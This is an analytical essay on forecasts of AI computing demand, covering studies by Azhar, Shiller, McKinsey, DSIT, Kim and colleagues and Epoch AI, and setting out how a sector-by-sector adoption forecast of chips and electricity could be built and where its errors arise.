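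Azhar and colleagues also expected models to grow, with agents in 2028 running on models that use about 3 trillion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, one agent would need 1.2×10^19 operations a day. Employees would also query even larger models themselves, but would use so few tokens that this adds only a few per cent. To account for consumers, they added 15 per cent to the business total, because Microsoft earned about 15 per cent as much from home users of Office as from businesses.

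The total came to about 2×10^30 operations in 2028, or 34 per cent of the AI computing that data centres could supply. They rounded supply to 4×10^30, which makes the share look larger. They advised businesses to prepare for much cheaper compute rather than for scarcity.

By 2026 compute was scarce. The table sets their assumptions beside the evidence, using their growth rates to work back from 2028 to 2026.

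| Assumption | Forecast | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per employee per day | 0.8 million in 2026, 2 million in 2028 | At most 0.8 million at the median Ramp company, 24 million at Meta |
| World tokens per year | About 330 quadrillion in 2028 | About 160 quadrillion by spring 2026 |
| Parameters used per token by agents | 600 billion in 2026, 3 trillion in 2028 | 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, perhaps 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5 |
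| Operations that chips can supply per year | 1.6×10^30 in 2026 | About 1.6×10^30 at the end of 2026 |

The supply figure was very accurate. It assumes that chips run at half speed, and at that speed 52 million H100-equivalents can perform almost exactly that many operations. The token figure was too low. By spring 2026, traffic had reached half the level forecast for 2028, and even at the slowest recent growth rate for Google's traffic, 4.7-fold a year, it would pass that level before the end of 2026.

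The forecast underestimated tokens, but it overestimated model size by more. If every token in 2026 had used 300 billion parameters, processing the world's tokens would have taken about 10^29 operations a year. That is a twentieth of the forecast for 2028, so the underestimate of tokens can't explain the shortage.

Azhar and colleagues wrongly expected inference to take "the lion's share" of the compute generative AI needs, so they left training out of their total. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers. If inference takes 34 per cent of supply but makes up only a third of developers' demand, their total demand is about equal to supply. The forecast for 2028 could therefore prove accurate even if compute remains scarce.

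Azhar and colleagues warned that electricity might run short before chips did. They assumed that all the work would run on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and calculated that 2×10^30 operations would take about 440 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used at the time. H100s would need less than half as much. Shortages of power and buildings held back some projects in 2026, but so did shortages of wafers and memory, which Azhar and colleagues had expected manufacturers to supply.

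### Why Shiller thinks compute will be sufficient

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities also counts users, but only to estimate how many AI systems might seem to deserve moral consideration. A "digital mind" here has several traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. Virtual friends would usually qualify, but a tool that only writes code might not.

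For each role digital minds might fill, such as friend, tutor, pet or employee, Shiller estimated when a good product would appear, how many people might want it and how fast they would adopt it. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the ranges of these estimates. The medians for each role add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050.

Shiller separately estimated how many digital minds the world's chips could run. In the moderate scenario, chips can perform 6.2×10^23 operations a second in 2030. If 0.01 per cent of that goes to digital minds, and each needs as much compute as a small language model writing 100 tokens a second, the chips could run 44 million, nine times the median demand. By 2050 they could run 2.3 billion, still 1.7 times the median. Shiller concludes that people's interest in and comfort with digital minds will limit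 the numbers more than compute will.

For example, Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, about as long as people spend with their friends. If a billion people each had one and spread their conversations evenly over the week, 36 million would be active at any time. Running them on the small model would take only about 25,000 H100s at full speed. A model as demanding as the highest estimate for GPT-5 would need about a million, or 5 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

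The conclusion depends on how much computing a mind needs, though. Shiller also considers a benchmark of 10^15 operations a second, an estimate for the human brain. With that benchmark, the median forecast for 2050 would use 4 per cent of the world's compute in the moderate scenario, which is still feasible. The highest forecast, 91 billion minds, would need almost three times the world's compute if all of them ran at once. That forecast is very unlikely because it adds up the top of the range for every use, but compute would be a hard limit in that case.

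Supply-side forecasters reach the opposite view mainly because they include the uses that Shiller leaves out. Shiller accepts that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry might use almost unlimited compute, and expects much of that work to go to systems without minds. Shiller also considers how many products people would want if the products were almost free. A virtual researcher can work around the clock, whereas a virtual friend is useful only while its owner has time to talk. Shiller assumes that a virtual researcher does ten years of thinking in each calendar year, which is 280 times as much activity as a virtual friend. If 1 per cent of a billion virtual friends were researchers instead, and they used the same model, the compute needed would almost quadruple.

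The clearest error so far is on the supply side. Shiller's starting point for 2025 was 1.3×10^22 operations a second, which left out chips from earlier years. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 4×10^22. The extra compute strengthens Shiller's conclusion. The adoption forecasts are harder to check because it is unclear which of today's agents would count as digital minds. OpenAI's estimate of 10 to 20 million agent users in 2026 is above Shiller's median for 2030, but many of those agents only write code.

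### McKinsey's global scenarios

In 2025 McKinsey's *The cost of compute* gave three scenarios for how much AI data centre capacity the world would add by 2030. The central scenario adds 125 gigawatts to an implied 31, for a total of 156.

| Scenario | Capacity added by 2030 | Total in 2030 | Growth per year | Investment | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | 109 GW | 29% | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
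| Central | 125 GW | 156 GW | 38% | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated | 205 GW | 236 GW | 50% | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

McKinsey treats adoption as one of several forces behind the growth. It expects companies from carmakers to banks to build AI into their operations, and also mentions government spending and rivalry between cloud companies. It names the value businesses get from AI as one of the two main uncertainties.

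The other uncertainty is efficiency. McKinsey cites a report by DeepSeek that its V3 model cost about 36 times less to run than GPT-4o. McKinsey expects developers to offset such gains by training and experimenting more, so that total demand hardly changes. In effect, this assumes an elasticity of about 1. That may be right for developers, but the evidence that it holds for customers is much weaker.

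McKinsey's demand scenarios also depend on supply. Supply-chain problems and geopolitical tension help keep growth low in the constrained scenario, and they ease in the accelerated one. So if the world adds only 78 gigawatts, that won't show whether customers wanted less compute or builders couldn't deliver more.

Spending gives a rough idea of how the scenarios have fared. The five largest cloud companies were expected to invest about $525 billion in AI in 2026. If McKinsey's five years run from 2026 to 2030, their spending would have to grow 17 per cent a year to reach the constrained total, 35 per cent to reach the central one and 57 per cent to reach the accelerated one. The growth actually needed is lower, because other companies also build data centres and McKinsey's totals include power plants that utilities pay for.

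All three scenarios were still possible at the end of 2026. Nvidia forecast 75 per cent revenue growth for its next fiscal year, faster than even the accelerated scenario requires, but that forecast covers only one year. In dozens of interviews, McKinsey had found that chief executives hesitated to build at the maximum rate because they were unsure about future demand.

### The UK government's forecast

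The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published McKinsey projections that the country's demand for compute will rise from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to between 7.4 and 13.6 gigawatts in 2035, with a central figure of 9.6. The three scenarios all include 2.4 gigawatts for ordinary computing, so they differ only in AI's demand, which is 5.0, 7.2 or 11.2 gigawatts. DSIT calls the analysis preliminary and says it isn't an official government forecast.

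McKinsey's forecast is one of the few built directly from estimates for individual industries. McKinsey estimated how much work AI could automate in each industry and how much value that would create. It used each industry's adoption rate, and the computing that typical uses need, to estimate what firms would spend on generative AI. It then divided this spending by the cost of running a watt of computing capacity.

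Suppose UK banks would spend £950 million a year on generative AI and a watt costs £9.50 a year, roughly DSIT's figure for London. The banks would then need 100 megawatts. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt at the same cost per watt, the same spending still buys 100 megawatts, but twice the computing. Unless McKinsey adjusts the spending, the method therefore assumes that the price elasticity of demand for compute is exactly 1.

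McKinsey estimated the other parts of demand differently. For consumers, it multiplied the daily number of conversations per person by the compute each conversation needs. For training, it extended past growth in developers' costs. It calculated the remaining AI workloads from global demand for AI servers. It based that demand partly on forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, so this part of the demand forecast is partly a supply forecast.

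DSIT gives survey figures for current AI adoption, such as 37 per cent of firms in information and communications and 32 per cent in professional and technical services. But it doesn't publish the adoption rates, spending or computing needs that McKinsey used for any industry. An outsider therefore can't tell whether banks, shops or hospitals account for most of the projected growth, or how the total would change if one of them adopted AI more slowly.

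McKinsey modelled business use by industry up to 2035, but modelled consumer use, training and the rest of demand only to 2030 and then extended them in line with global trends. In the central scenario, total demand grows 21 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030 and less than 9 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. DSIT's yearly figures don't show business use separately, so the slowdown could reflect McKinsey's view of UK industries, the global trends or both.

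The industry detail may have made little difference to McKinsey's central forecast of UK demand in 2030, which is 6.3 gigawatts. A forecaster could have come within 5 per cent of that by assuming that the UK would keep the 3 per cent share of the world's data centre capacity it had in 2024. DSIT expects UK data centres to provide 3.3 gigawatts in 2030, or 1.5 per cent of the world's capacity. This implies a world total of 220 gigawatts, and 3 per cent of that is 6.6 gigawatts.

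DSIT calls the difference between demand and domestic supply a compute gap, and puts it at 3 gigawatts in the central case and about 5 in the high case. Britain could have this gap even if the world had plenty of compute, because many British users can rely on data centres abroad. They can't do so when they need very fast responses or have to keep sensitive data in the country.

There is little evidence yet on how the forecast has fared. The share of UK businesses using AI rose from 13 to 21 per cent in the year to July 2025, but most of the forecast period came later, and the survey counts any use of AI, however small.

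### Demand that depends on income and prices

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to GCAM, a model that energy researchers use to study electricity, land use and emissions. In GCAM, prices adjust until supply and demand match in each market. The paper models AI computing as a new industry that competes for electricity with existing ones such as cement and aluminium. Its scenarios cover the United States until 2050.

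Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy each operation needs:

E(t) = S(t)·γ(t)

S depends on national income and the price of AI computing. The central price elasticity is 0.7 in the terms used so far. The income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for each one per cent rise in income, is 2.5. A demand curve with these elasticities has the form

S = A·Y^2.5·p^(−0.7)

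where Y is income. If income grows 2 per cent a year and the price stays the same, demand grows about 5 per cent a year. Adoption by separate industries doesn't appear in the model. Kim and colleagues treat it as part of the response to income, on the view that richer economies put AI to more uses.

In Kim and colleagues' baseline, AI uses about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases mid-century demand by about 150 per cent. Changing the price elasticity to 0.2 or 1.2 changes it by at most 5 per cent, and they conclude that AI demand responds only weakly to prices.

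That conclusion follows largely from their other assumptions. In their tests of price elasticity, the energy needed for each operation never falls and other costs are fixed, so the price hardly changes and the elasticity has little effect on demand. If the price fell 13-fold, as the price of a given AI capability has done in a year, demand would rise 1.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.2 and 22-fold with an elasticity of 1.2.

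The baseline value of γ also makes the computing estimates hard to compare with other forecasts. It corresponds to about 13 billion operations per joule, whereas an H100 at full speed performs about 1.3 trillion per joule, even counting 1,500 watts for the chip and its share of the data centre. This helps explain why the baseline forecast is only about 2×10^28 AI operations in the United States in 2030, a hundredth of what Azhar and colleagues expected worldwide in 2028. The electricity figures are more useful, because Kim and colleagues scaled γ to match observed electricity use.

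Kim and colleagues also tested what happens if chips become more efficient. Electricity demand falls in both of their scenarios. In the faster one, where performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, it falls to levels they call implausibly low. In their model, people don't use much more AI when it becomes more efficient, so most of the gain saves electricity. AI companies have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing instead. Kim and colleagues present the scenarios as a way to find out when demand outweighs efficiency, rather than as a single forecast.

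### Demand derived from automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates how much the world invests based on what compute can earn. In the model, a hypothetical planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. The planner buys more compute whenever the extra output is worth more than the consumption given up.

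The stock of compute, Q, changes according to

dQ/dt = I·H − δ·Q

where I is spending on chips at their normal price, H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys and δ is the share of the stock lost each year to wear and obsolescence. Epoch AI puts δ at around 30 per cent. Research raises H, and it also raises S, the efficiency of software. Effective compute is Q multiplied by S. Better software therefore improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases.

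The planner uses some of this effective compute for training, which lets AI do new tasks, and the rest for inference, which adds digital workers to tasks AI can already do. Suppose automation began in earnest when training reached 10^28 effective operations, and AI could do every task at 10^36. Between those points, each tenfold increase in training compute would automate another eighth of the tasks that remained at 10^28. Both numbers are invented for this example, and users of the model can choose their own.

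Buying chips quickly costs more. If x is the capacity bought in a year divided by the existing stock, the average price is the normal price multiplied by

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

Here a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. The table uses a = 1 and χ = 3.

| Capacity bought in a year, relative to the stock | Average price, relative to normal |
|---|---|
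| 25% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.6× |
| 100% | 2.3× |
| 200% | 4.3× |

A calculation for the H100 shows how this limits demand. Epoch AI puts the chip's price at about $30,000. If the chip loses 30 per cent of its value in a year and the money could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, it has to earn $10,500 a year, or $1.20 an hour, before power and other costs. If buyers tried to double the stock in a year and the price rose 2.3-fold, the chip would have to earn about $2.80 an hour. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, so buying one would have been well worth it at the normal price but not worth it at the higher price.

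McKinsey's scenarios imply that a gigawatt costs less when building is faster, at $39 billion in the fastest scenario compared with $47 billion in the slowest. At $47 billion per gigawatt, the fastest scenario would cost $9.7 trillion instead of $7.9 trillion, and builders would need more revenue to justify it.

Because users choose many of the inputs, GATE has no single forecast to compare with events. Some of its evidence is already out of date. Epoch AI cited studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, but more recent estimates are 6 to 8 months. Faster software progress makes each chip more productive and brings automation closer, which gives the planner more reason to invest.

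Real investors also know much less than the planner, who in the basic version can foresee exactly what compute will earn. An optional part of the model makes investors unsure how much compute automation requires, which Epoch AI expects to lower investment. The basic version is better for estimating how much compute would be worth building than how much companies will build. It treats work as a single range of tasks, without separate industries, and leaves out how rising incomes change what people buy, an effect that drives the results in GCAM.

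### Where the forecasts disagree most

US electricity use in 2030 is a good basis for comparison. The table assumes that the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI capacity, its share of the compute added since 2022, and that data centres run at full power all year. This probably makes every figure except the first somewhat too high.

| Forecast | World AI capacity in 2030 | US electricity for AI in 2030 |
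|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, baseline | – | 420 TWh |
| McKinsey, constrained | 109 GW | 690 TWh |
| McKinsey, central | 156 GW | 980 TWh |
| McKinsey, accelerated | 236 GW | 1,490 TWh |
| AI Futures Project, from supply | 300 GW | 1,890 TWh |

The supply-side forecast is 4.5 times as high as the lowest demand forecast. McKinsey's central scenario for 2030 is higher than Kim and colleagues' baseline for 2050. At the start of 2026, US AI data centres would have used about 190 terawatt-hours a year at full power. If capacity grew 38 per cent a year, as in McKinsey's central scenario, that use would reach Kim and colleagues' figure for 2030 in mid-2028.

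Kim and colleagues' forecast is lower mainly because demand in their model grows with the economy. Even Matsuoka's cautious estimate is that underlying demand for tokens at least doubles every year. For income growth of 2 per cent to explain a doubling, the income elasticity would have to be about 35, ten times the highest value Kim and colleagues tested. AI use has grown fast because new people adopt it and models can do more, neither of which depends much on national income. An income elasticity may work better once most firms use AI, as it does for electricity or air travel.

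The gap between McKinsey and the AI Futures Project is smaller, and it depends on funding as well as demand. Going from 30 to 300 gigawatts would cost about $11 trillion at McKinsey's central cost per gigawatt. Starting from $525 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 78 per cent a year and pass $5 trillion in 2030 alone. McKinsey's central scenario needs less than half that growth rate, so spending in 2027 and 2028 should show which forecast is closer.

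## What would a forecast based on AI adoption in each sector require?

McKinsey's UK model comes closest to a forecast that adds up the compute each industry will need, though DSIT did not publish the adoption rates or usage figures behind it. The arithmetic of such a forecast is simple, but finding good inputs and allowing for how prices change them is much harder.

### The calculation

For a sector i, the number of operations its workers need in a day is

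Dᵢ = Wᵢ · aᵢ · uᵢ · cᵢ

Here W is the number of workers, and a is the adoption rate, the share of workers who use AI on a given day. Usage intensity, u, is the number of output tokens per user per day, and c is the number of operations per output token, including the work of reading the input. In some sectors, it is easier to count tasks than workers. An insurer's demand could be the number of claims it receives, times the share that AI handles, times the tokens per claim, times the operations per token.

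The forecaster then adds up the sectors and converts the total to chips:

N = k·(ΣDᵢ + G) / (86,400·v·η) + R

G is the daily compute for consumers and for agents that no particular worker directs. A day has 86,400 seconds. A chip's full speed is v, and η is utilisation, the share of that speed that chips reach in practice. The peak load factor, k, is demand at the busiest time divided by average demand. R is the number of chips that developers use for training and research.

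Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers, 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, covers the first part of this calculation. The table starts from the lower figure, which is based on use at Meta, and calculates how many chips it would require.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 30 million | 30 million |
| Daily users | 47% | 14.1 million |
| Output tokens per user per day | 1 million | 14.1 trillion a day, or 163 million a second |
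| Operations per output token | 384 billion | 5.4×10^24 a day |
| Peak load | 2× the average | 1.25×10^20 operations a second |
| H100s at 30% of full speed | 6×10^14 operations a second each | 209,000 H100s |
| Training and research | 2× the chips for serving | 627,000 H100s in total |

The operations figure assumes that everyone uses Kimi K2.6, which needs at least 64 billion operations per token, and sends 25 input tokens for each output token. It also assumes, as Epoch AI does when it calculates prices, that providers cache 80 per cent of the input. Chips then process six tokens for each output token, counting the output token itself. The last three inputs are round numbers for illustration, though the last roughly matches Anthropic's spending.

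The total is about 3 per cent of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Without caching, it would be 2.7 million H100s, or 14 per cent.

Epoch AI's software estimate is a range for what engineers might want, which is probably much more than they used. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, AI models worldwide generated about 190 million output tokens a second in the spring of 2026. The low end of the estimate is 85 per cent of that, and the high end is 21 times as much.

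Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 to 50 million, which widens the range further, to between 0.1 and 7 billion tokens a second. The low estimate could also be too low for a workforce that uses AI as heavily as Meta's. Meta's rate is an average over all its employees, including any who don't use AI, so applying it only to daily users adjusts for non-users twice.

### How many workers use AI?

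Surveys of AI use in the United States around the end of 2025 give very different adoption rates because they count different things. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three of these surveys for the Federal Reserve. The table adds an employment-weighted figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

| What the survey counts | Share |
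|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI at work daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
| The same measure, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The equation needs the first of these because it multiplies that figure by tokens per user per day. Using the last one instead would overstate demand more than sixfold.

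Counts of firms mostly describe small businesses. About 57 per cent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 per cent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Firms counted as adopters may also use AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

The best data by industry come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects firms' answers about AI every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports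 that farming, transport and construction lagged in an earlier round. These figures give only the share of firms that use AI. Allen gives shares of workers for some industries, including 63 per cent in finance and 62 per cent in professional services, but these count any use at work, however rare.

Changes in the survey's wording make trends hard to follow. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about use in any business function. Allen found that with the new wording, reported adoption jumped by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing, so the change affected comparisons between industries as well as the total. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and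 “Super Intelligence”*).

Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they cover a less representative group of businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9 per cent and explains that it covers businesses in Ramp's transaction data. The Census Bureau's figure for all firms at about the same time was 24.6 per cent.

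A British survey collects data closer to the equation's inputs. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) reports interviews with 3,503 businesses about the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it. A forecaster would still have to convert those answers into tokens.

The 47 per cent for software engineers comes from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The 2026 survey instead asked which kinds of AI tools developers use, so it no longer gives a figure for daily use.

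### Where will adoption level off?

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. Forecasters often describe this S shape with a logistic curve:

a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). Data from this period can be used to estimate r and the product K·e^(−rm), but not K and m separately, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same product as a low ceiling with an early one.

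Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who works with health care firms, lists the Census results under the survey wording used from November 2025 to early October 2026. The share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent over that period. The table shows three logistic curves fitted through those two points.

| Assumed ceiling | Curve's value in late April 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2030 |
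|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.0% | 39% |
| 60% | 20.8% | 54% |
| 100% | 20.7% | 73% |

In April the curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points. The survey is too noisy to show which one fits best, since its result fell by 1.4 points from one round to the next in early 2026. But by 2030 the highest forecast is almost twice the lowest.

The ceiling on adoption in a sector can also change as AI gains new abilities. A builder with no use for a chatbot may want an agent that orders materials and follows up on late deliveries, and once such an agent works well, many more building firms become potential users. Forecasters can't predict this increase by fitting a curve to chatbot adoption, however many data points they have.

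### How much does each user need?

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Converting hours into tokens gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI assumes that the slowest speed users find acceptable is about 35 tokens a second. A chatbot that wrote at that speed for the whole 1.5 hours a week would produce about 38,000 tokens per working day. To reach the Meta rate of 1 million tokens a day, a model would have to write at that speed for about eight hours a day, which is plausible for someone who runs agents but not for someone who reads every answer.

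AI companies have better data but publish little of it by industry. OpenAI has reported how fast token use grew among its own staff in different roles, and Google reports the total number of tokens it processes. Neither shows how many tokens banks or hospitals use.

OpenRouter's records come closest to showing AI use by sector. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming rose from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late that year. They classified a sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts by subject, so requests from a bank's programmer count under programming, not finance. The records also omit the models, often small ones, that companies run on their own machines.

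The same data help estimate computation per token, c. The average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, while the average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400. The latest averages give about 15 input tokens per output token, whereas Epoch AI assumes eight for general use. The higher ratio raises computation per output token by almost 80 per cent if nothing is cached. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while the length of other requests barely changed, so c has to differ by sector.

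The computation a request needs depends as much on the size of the model as on the length of the request, but closed developers rarely disclose model size, so even the estimated range for GPT-5 spans a factor of six. DSIT cites a McKinsey estimate that computation per token could grow up to 1.3-fold a year, which would compound to as much as 3.7-fold over five years.

### Software and health care in 2030

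The software estimate can now be projected to 2030 and compared with health care, which uses far less AI than the software sector. Health care is a useful example because its adoption rate is close to the average for all firms. Kent Applied reports that 27.6 per cent of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 per cent of all firms. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

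Suppose the sector has 20 million workers, roughly its size in the United States, and 12 per cent of them use AI daily, the average for all US workers in late 2025. If each user sends 20 requests a day and each reply is 400 tokens long, the average on OpenRouter, the sector needs about 220,000 output tokens a second. That is about 1/700 of the software estimate.

The table projects both sectors from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, starting from the Meta rate for software. Daily use follows a logistic curve with r = 0.5 and either a low ceiling (60 per cent of engineers and 30 per cent of health workers) or a high one (95 and 90 per cent). Tokens per user grow 1.5-fold or threefold a year, and the number of workers stays the same.

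| Output tokens per second in 2030 | Use per worker grows 1.5× a year | Use per worker grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, low ceiling | 1.5 billion | 50 billion |
| Software, high ceiling | 2.3 billion | 74 billion |
| Health care, low ceiling | 4 million | 120 million |
| Health care, high ceiling | 8 million | 260 million |

The choice of adoption ceiling changes the software figure by a factor of 1.5, and the growth in use per worker changes it by a factor of 32. Adoption matters a little more in health care, where it starts lower, but the choice of ceiling still changes the result by only about a factor of two.

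In the highest software case, demand grows about 454-fold in five years, almost exactly as much as capacity would grow at Epoch AI's rate of 3.4-fold a year. In the other three cases, software engineers would use a shrinking share of the world's chips, and other demand would have to make up the rest.

Health care adds almost nothing to the total in any case, though the comparison counts health workers in only one country and engineers worldwide. If most workers use chatbots and a few workers direct agents, the total depends almost entirely on those few workers. Allen suggests that token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify investment in AI.

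If agents spread to health care and the same 2.4 million daily users used tokens at the Meta rate, they would need 28 million tokens a second, 125 times the starting estimate. A forecaster therefore has to judge when agents will become useful in each sector, which an adoption survey can't show. Counting tokens also misses part of health care's demand, because hospitals use AI to analyse scans and genetic data as well as text.

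### Demand from outside the workforce

Some compute use doesn't depend on how many workers use AI. Consumers chat with AI companions and make videos, and companies run agents that check transactions overnight. For these uses, it makes more sense to count what the AI produces than to count workers.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, did this for services that generate video from text. They recorded every public video on OpenAI's Sora for 54 days and tracked a public counter on another service, HeyGen, for 90 days. Together the two services produced about 133 million videos a year. Adding published figures from six other providers brought the total to 6.2 billion, but 3.8 billion of those came from Grok Imagine, so most of the estimate depends on one company's figures.

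Coignion and colleagues used a range of 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos to allow for services that publish nothing. They used the energy and time needed to make each video to calculate that the industry would need about 73,000 GPUs and 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. The GPU uses about 24 watt-hours to make an average video, but the total is about 100 watt-hours per video including idle chips, cooling, training and storage. A forecaster who multiplied the number of videos by 24 watt-hours would miss about three quarters of the electricity.

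Their main scenario also shows that electricity use depends on usage intensity as well as the number of users or outputs. The number of videos grows 12.8-fold by 2030, but electricity use grows 74-fold because the videos also get longer and sharper. Peak power reaches 8.1 gigawatts, about a third more than the average of 6.1.

### How errors compound

The forecast multiplies at least six uncertain inputs: workers, adoption, tokens per user, operations per token, chips per operation at the peak, and the extra chips for research. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that each input is within a factor of two of its true value. If all six were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 2^6, or 64.

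Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. The total is then uncertain by a factor of

e^(√6 · ln 2) ≈ 5.5

in either direction. A central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents would have a range of 18 to 550 million, wide enough to include both a glut and a severe shortage.

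The inputs are not independent. A much better model could raise adoption, tokens per user and operations per token together. If the errors in those three inputs always moved together, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 11 instead of 5.5.

Better data help most where the uncertainty is greatest. When all six inputs are uncertain by a factor of two, learning one of them exactly would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of 5.5 to 4.7. If tokens per user were instead uncertain by a factor of ten, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 16, and learning tokens per user exactly would reduce that to 4.7. This is a good reason to spend more effort on measuring usage than on refining adoption rates.

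Adding up forecasts for many sectors reduces the overall error less than one might expect. Errors in different sectors can cancel if the sectors are similar in size, but one sector may dominate the total. A mistake about operations per token would probably affect every sector and so not cancel.

### Solving for demand and supply together

Adoption and use both depend on the price of compute, which depends on how much compute exists. A simple sum leaves this out because it treats adoption and use as fixed. Suppose that software firms and offices each want 60 units of compute at a price of 1, and that suppliers can deliver 80. Software firms have few alternatives, so their price elasticity of demand is 0.5. Offices can more easily go without, so theirs is 1.5. The table shows the results if supply is fixed, and if it rises by 0.5 per cent for each one per cent rise in price.

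| | Simple sum | Supply fixed at 80 | Supply responds to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Software | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Offices | 60 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 92 |

The simple sum overstates the total in both cases. A forecaster who looked only at suppliers' current plans would predict 80 units, which is right if supply is fixed and too low if supply responds to price. But the forecaster couldn't tell from those plans that software firms will get more than half of the compute.

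In a full model, the forecaster would find the price by trial and error. The forecaster guesses a price, works out adoption, use and choice of AI model in each sector at that price, and adds up the chips needed. If the total is more than suppliers would deliver, the forecaster tries a higher price, and repeats this until the chips needed match the chips supplied.

Price affects the number of operations per token as well as the number of tokens. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users would switch to smaller models while the largest models would go to the most productive work, such as coding. Operations per token would then fall in offices but might not fall in software. AI companies would also have more reason to make their models cheaper to run.

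The model used by Kim and colleagues balances AI demand against electricity supply in this way, but it can't show the effect of a chip shortage because it treats the cost of chips as fixed.

Past shortages also distort the data that forecasters use to estimate demand. Suppose customers want 80 units of compute in one month, 120 in the next and 180 in the third, but their provider can supply only 100 a month. It therefore records sales of 80, 100 and 100. Growth seems to stop in the third month, although demand is still rising by 50 per cent a month. Sales in any month when a provider's chips were fully used are only a minimum estimate of demand.

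DSIT reports that demand for a British public research cluster exceeded its capacity by 350 per cent in one year. Its usage records would have shown less than a quarter of the compute researchers requested. But public compute costs researchers little, so their requests don't show how much they would have bought at market prices.

Some unmet demand for compute never leads to an application for it. Researchers in London who trained RETFound, an AI model that diagnoses eye disease, shrank their retinal images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, removing more than 98 per cent of the pixels. They did this partly because they lacked compute and partly because they had to store the data securely. A record of the chips they used would not show this unmet demand.

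### What would make the forecast credible?

AI companies could greatly improve these forecasts by publishing a few usage totals for each industry they sell to. The most useful would be output tokens, new input tokens and cached input tokens, since each needs a different amount of computing. Companies could group models into broad classes by computation per token without revealing their exact size. Hourly totals would show the peak load, and counts of refused or delayed requests would show how much demand is missing from sales records.

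Statistical agencies could ask what share of a firm's workers used AI yesterday, and how much the firm spent on it. When they change a question, they could ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for a few months, so forecasters could link the old series to the new one. Allen also calls for more research on the price and quantity of tokens that users buy.

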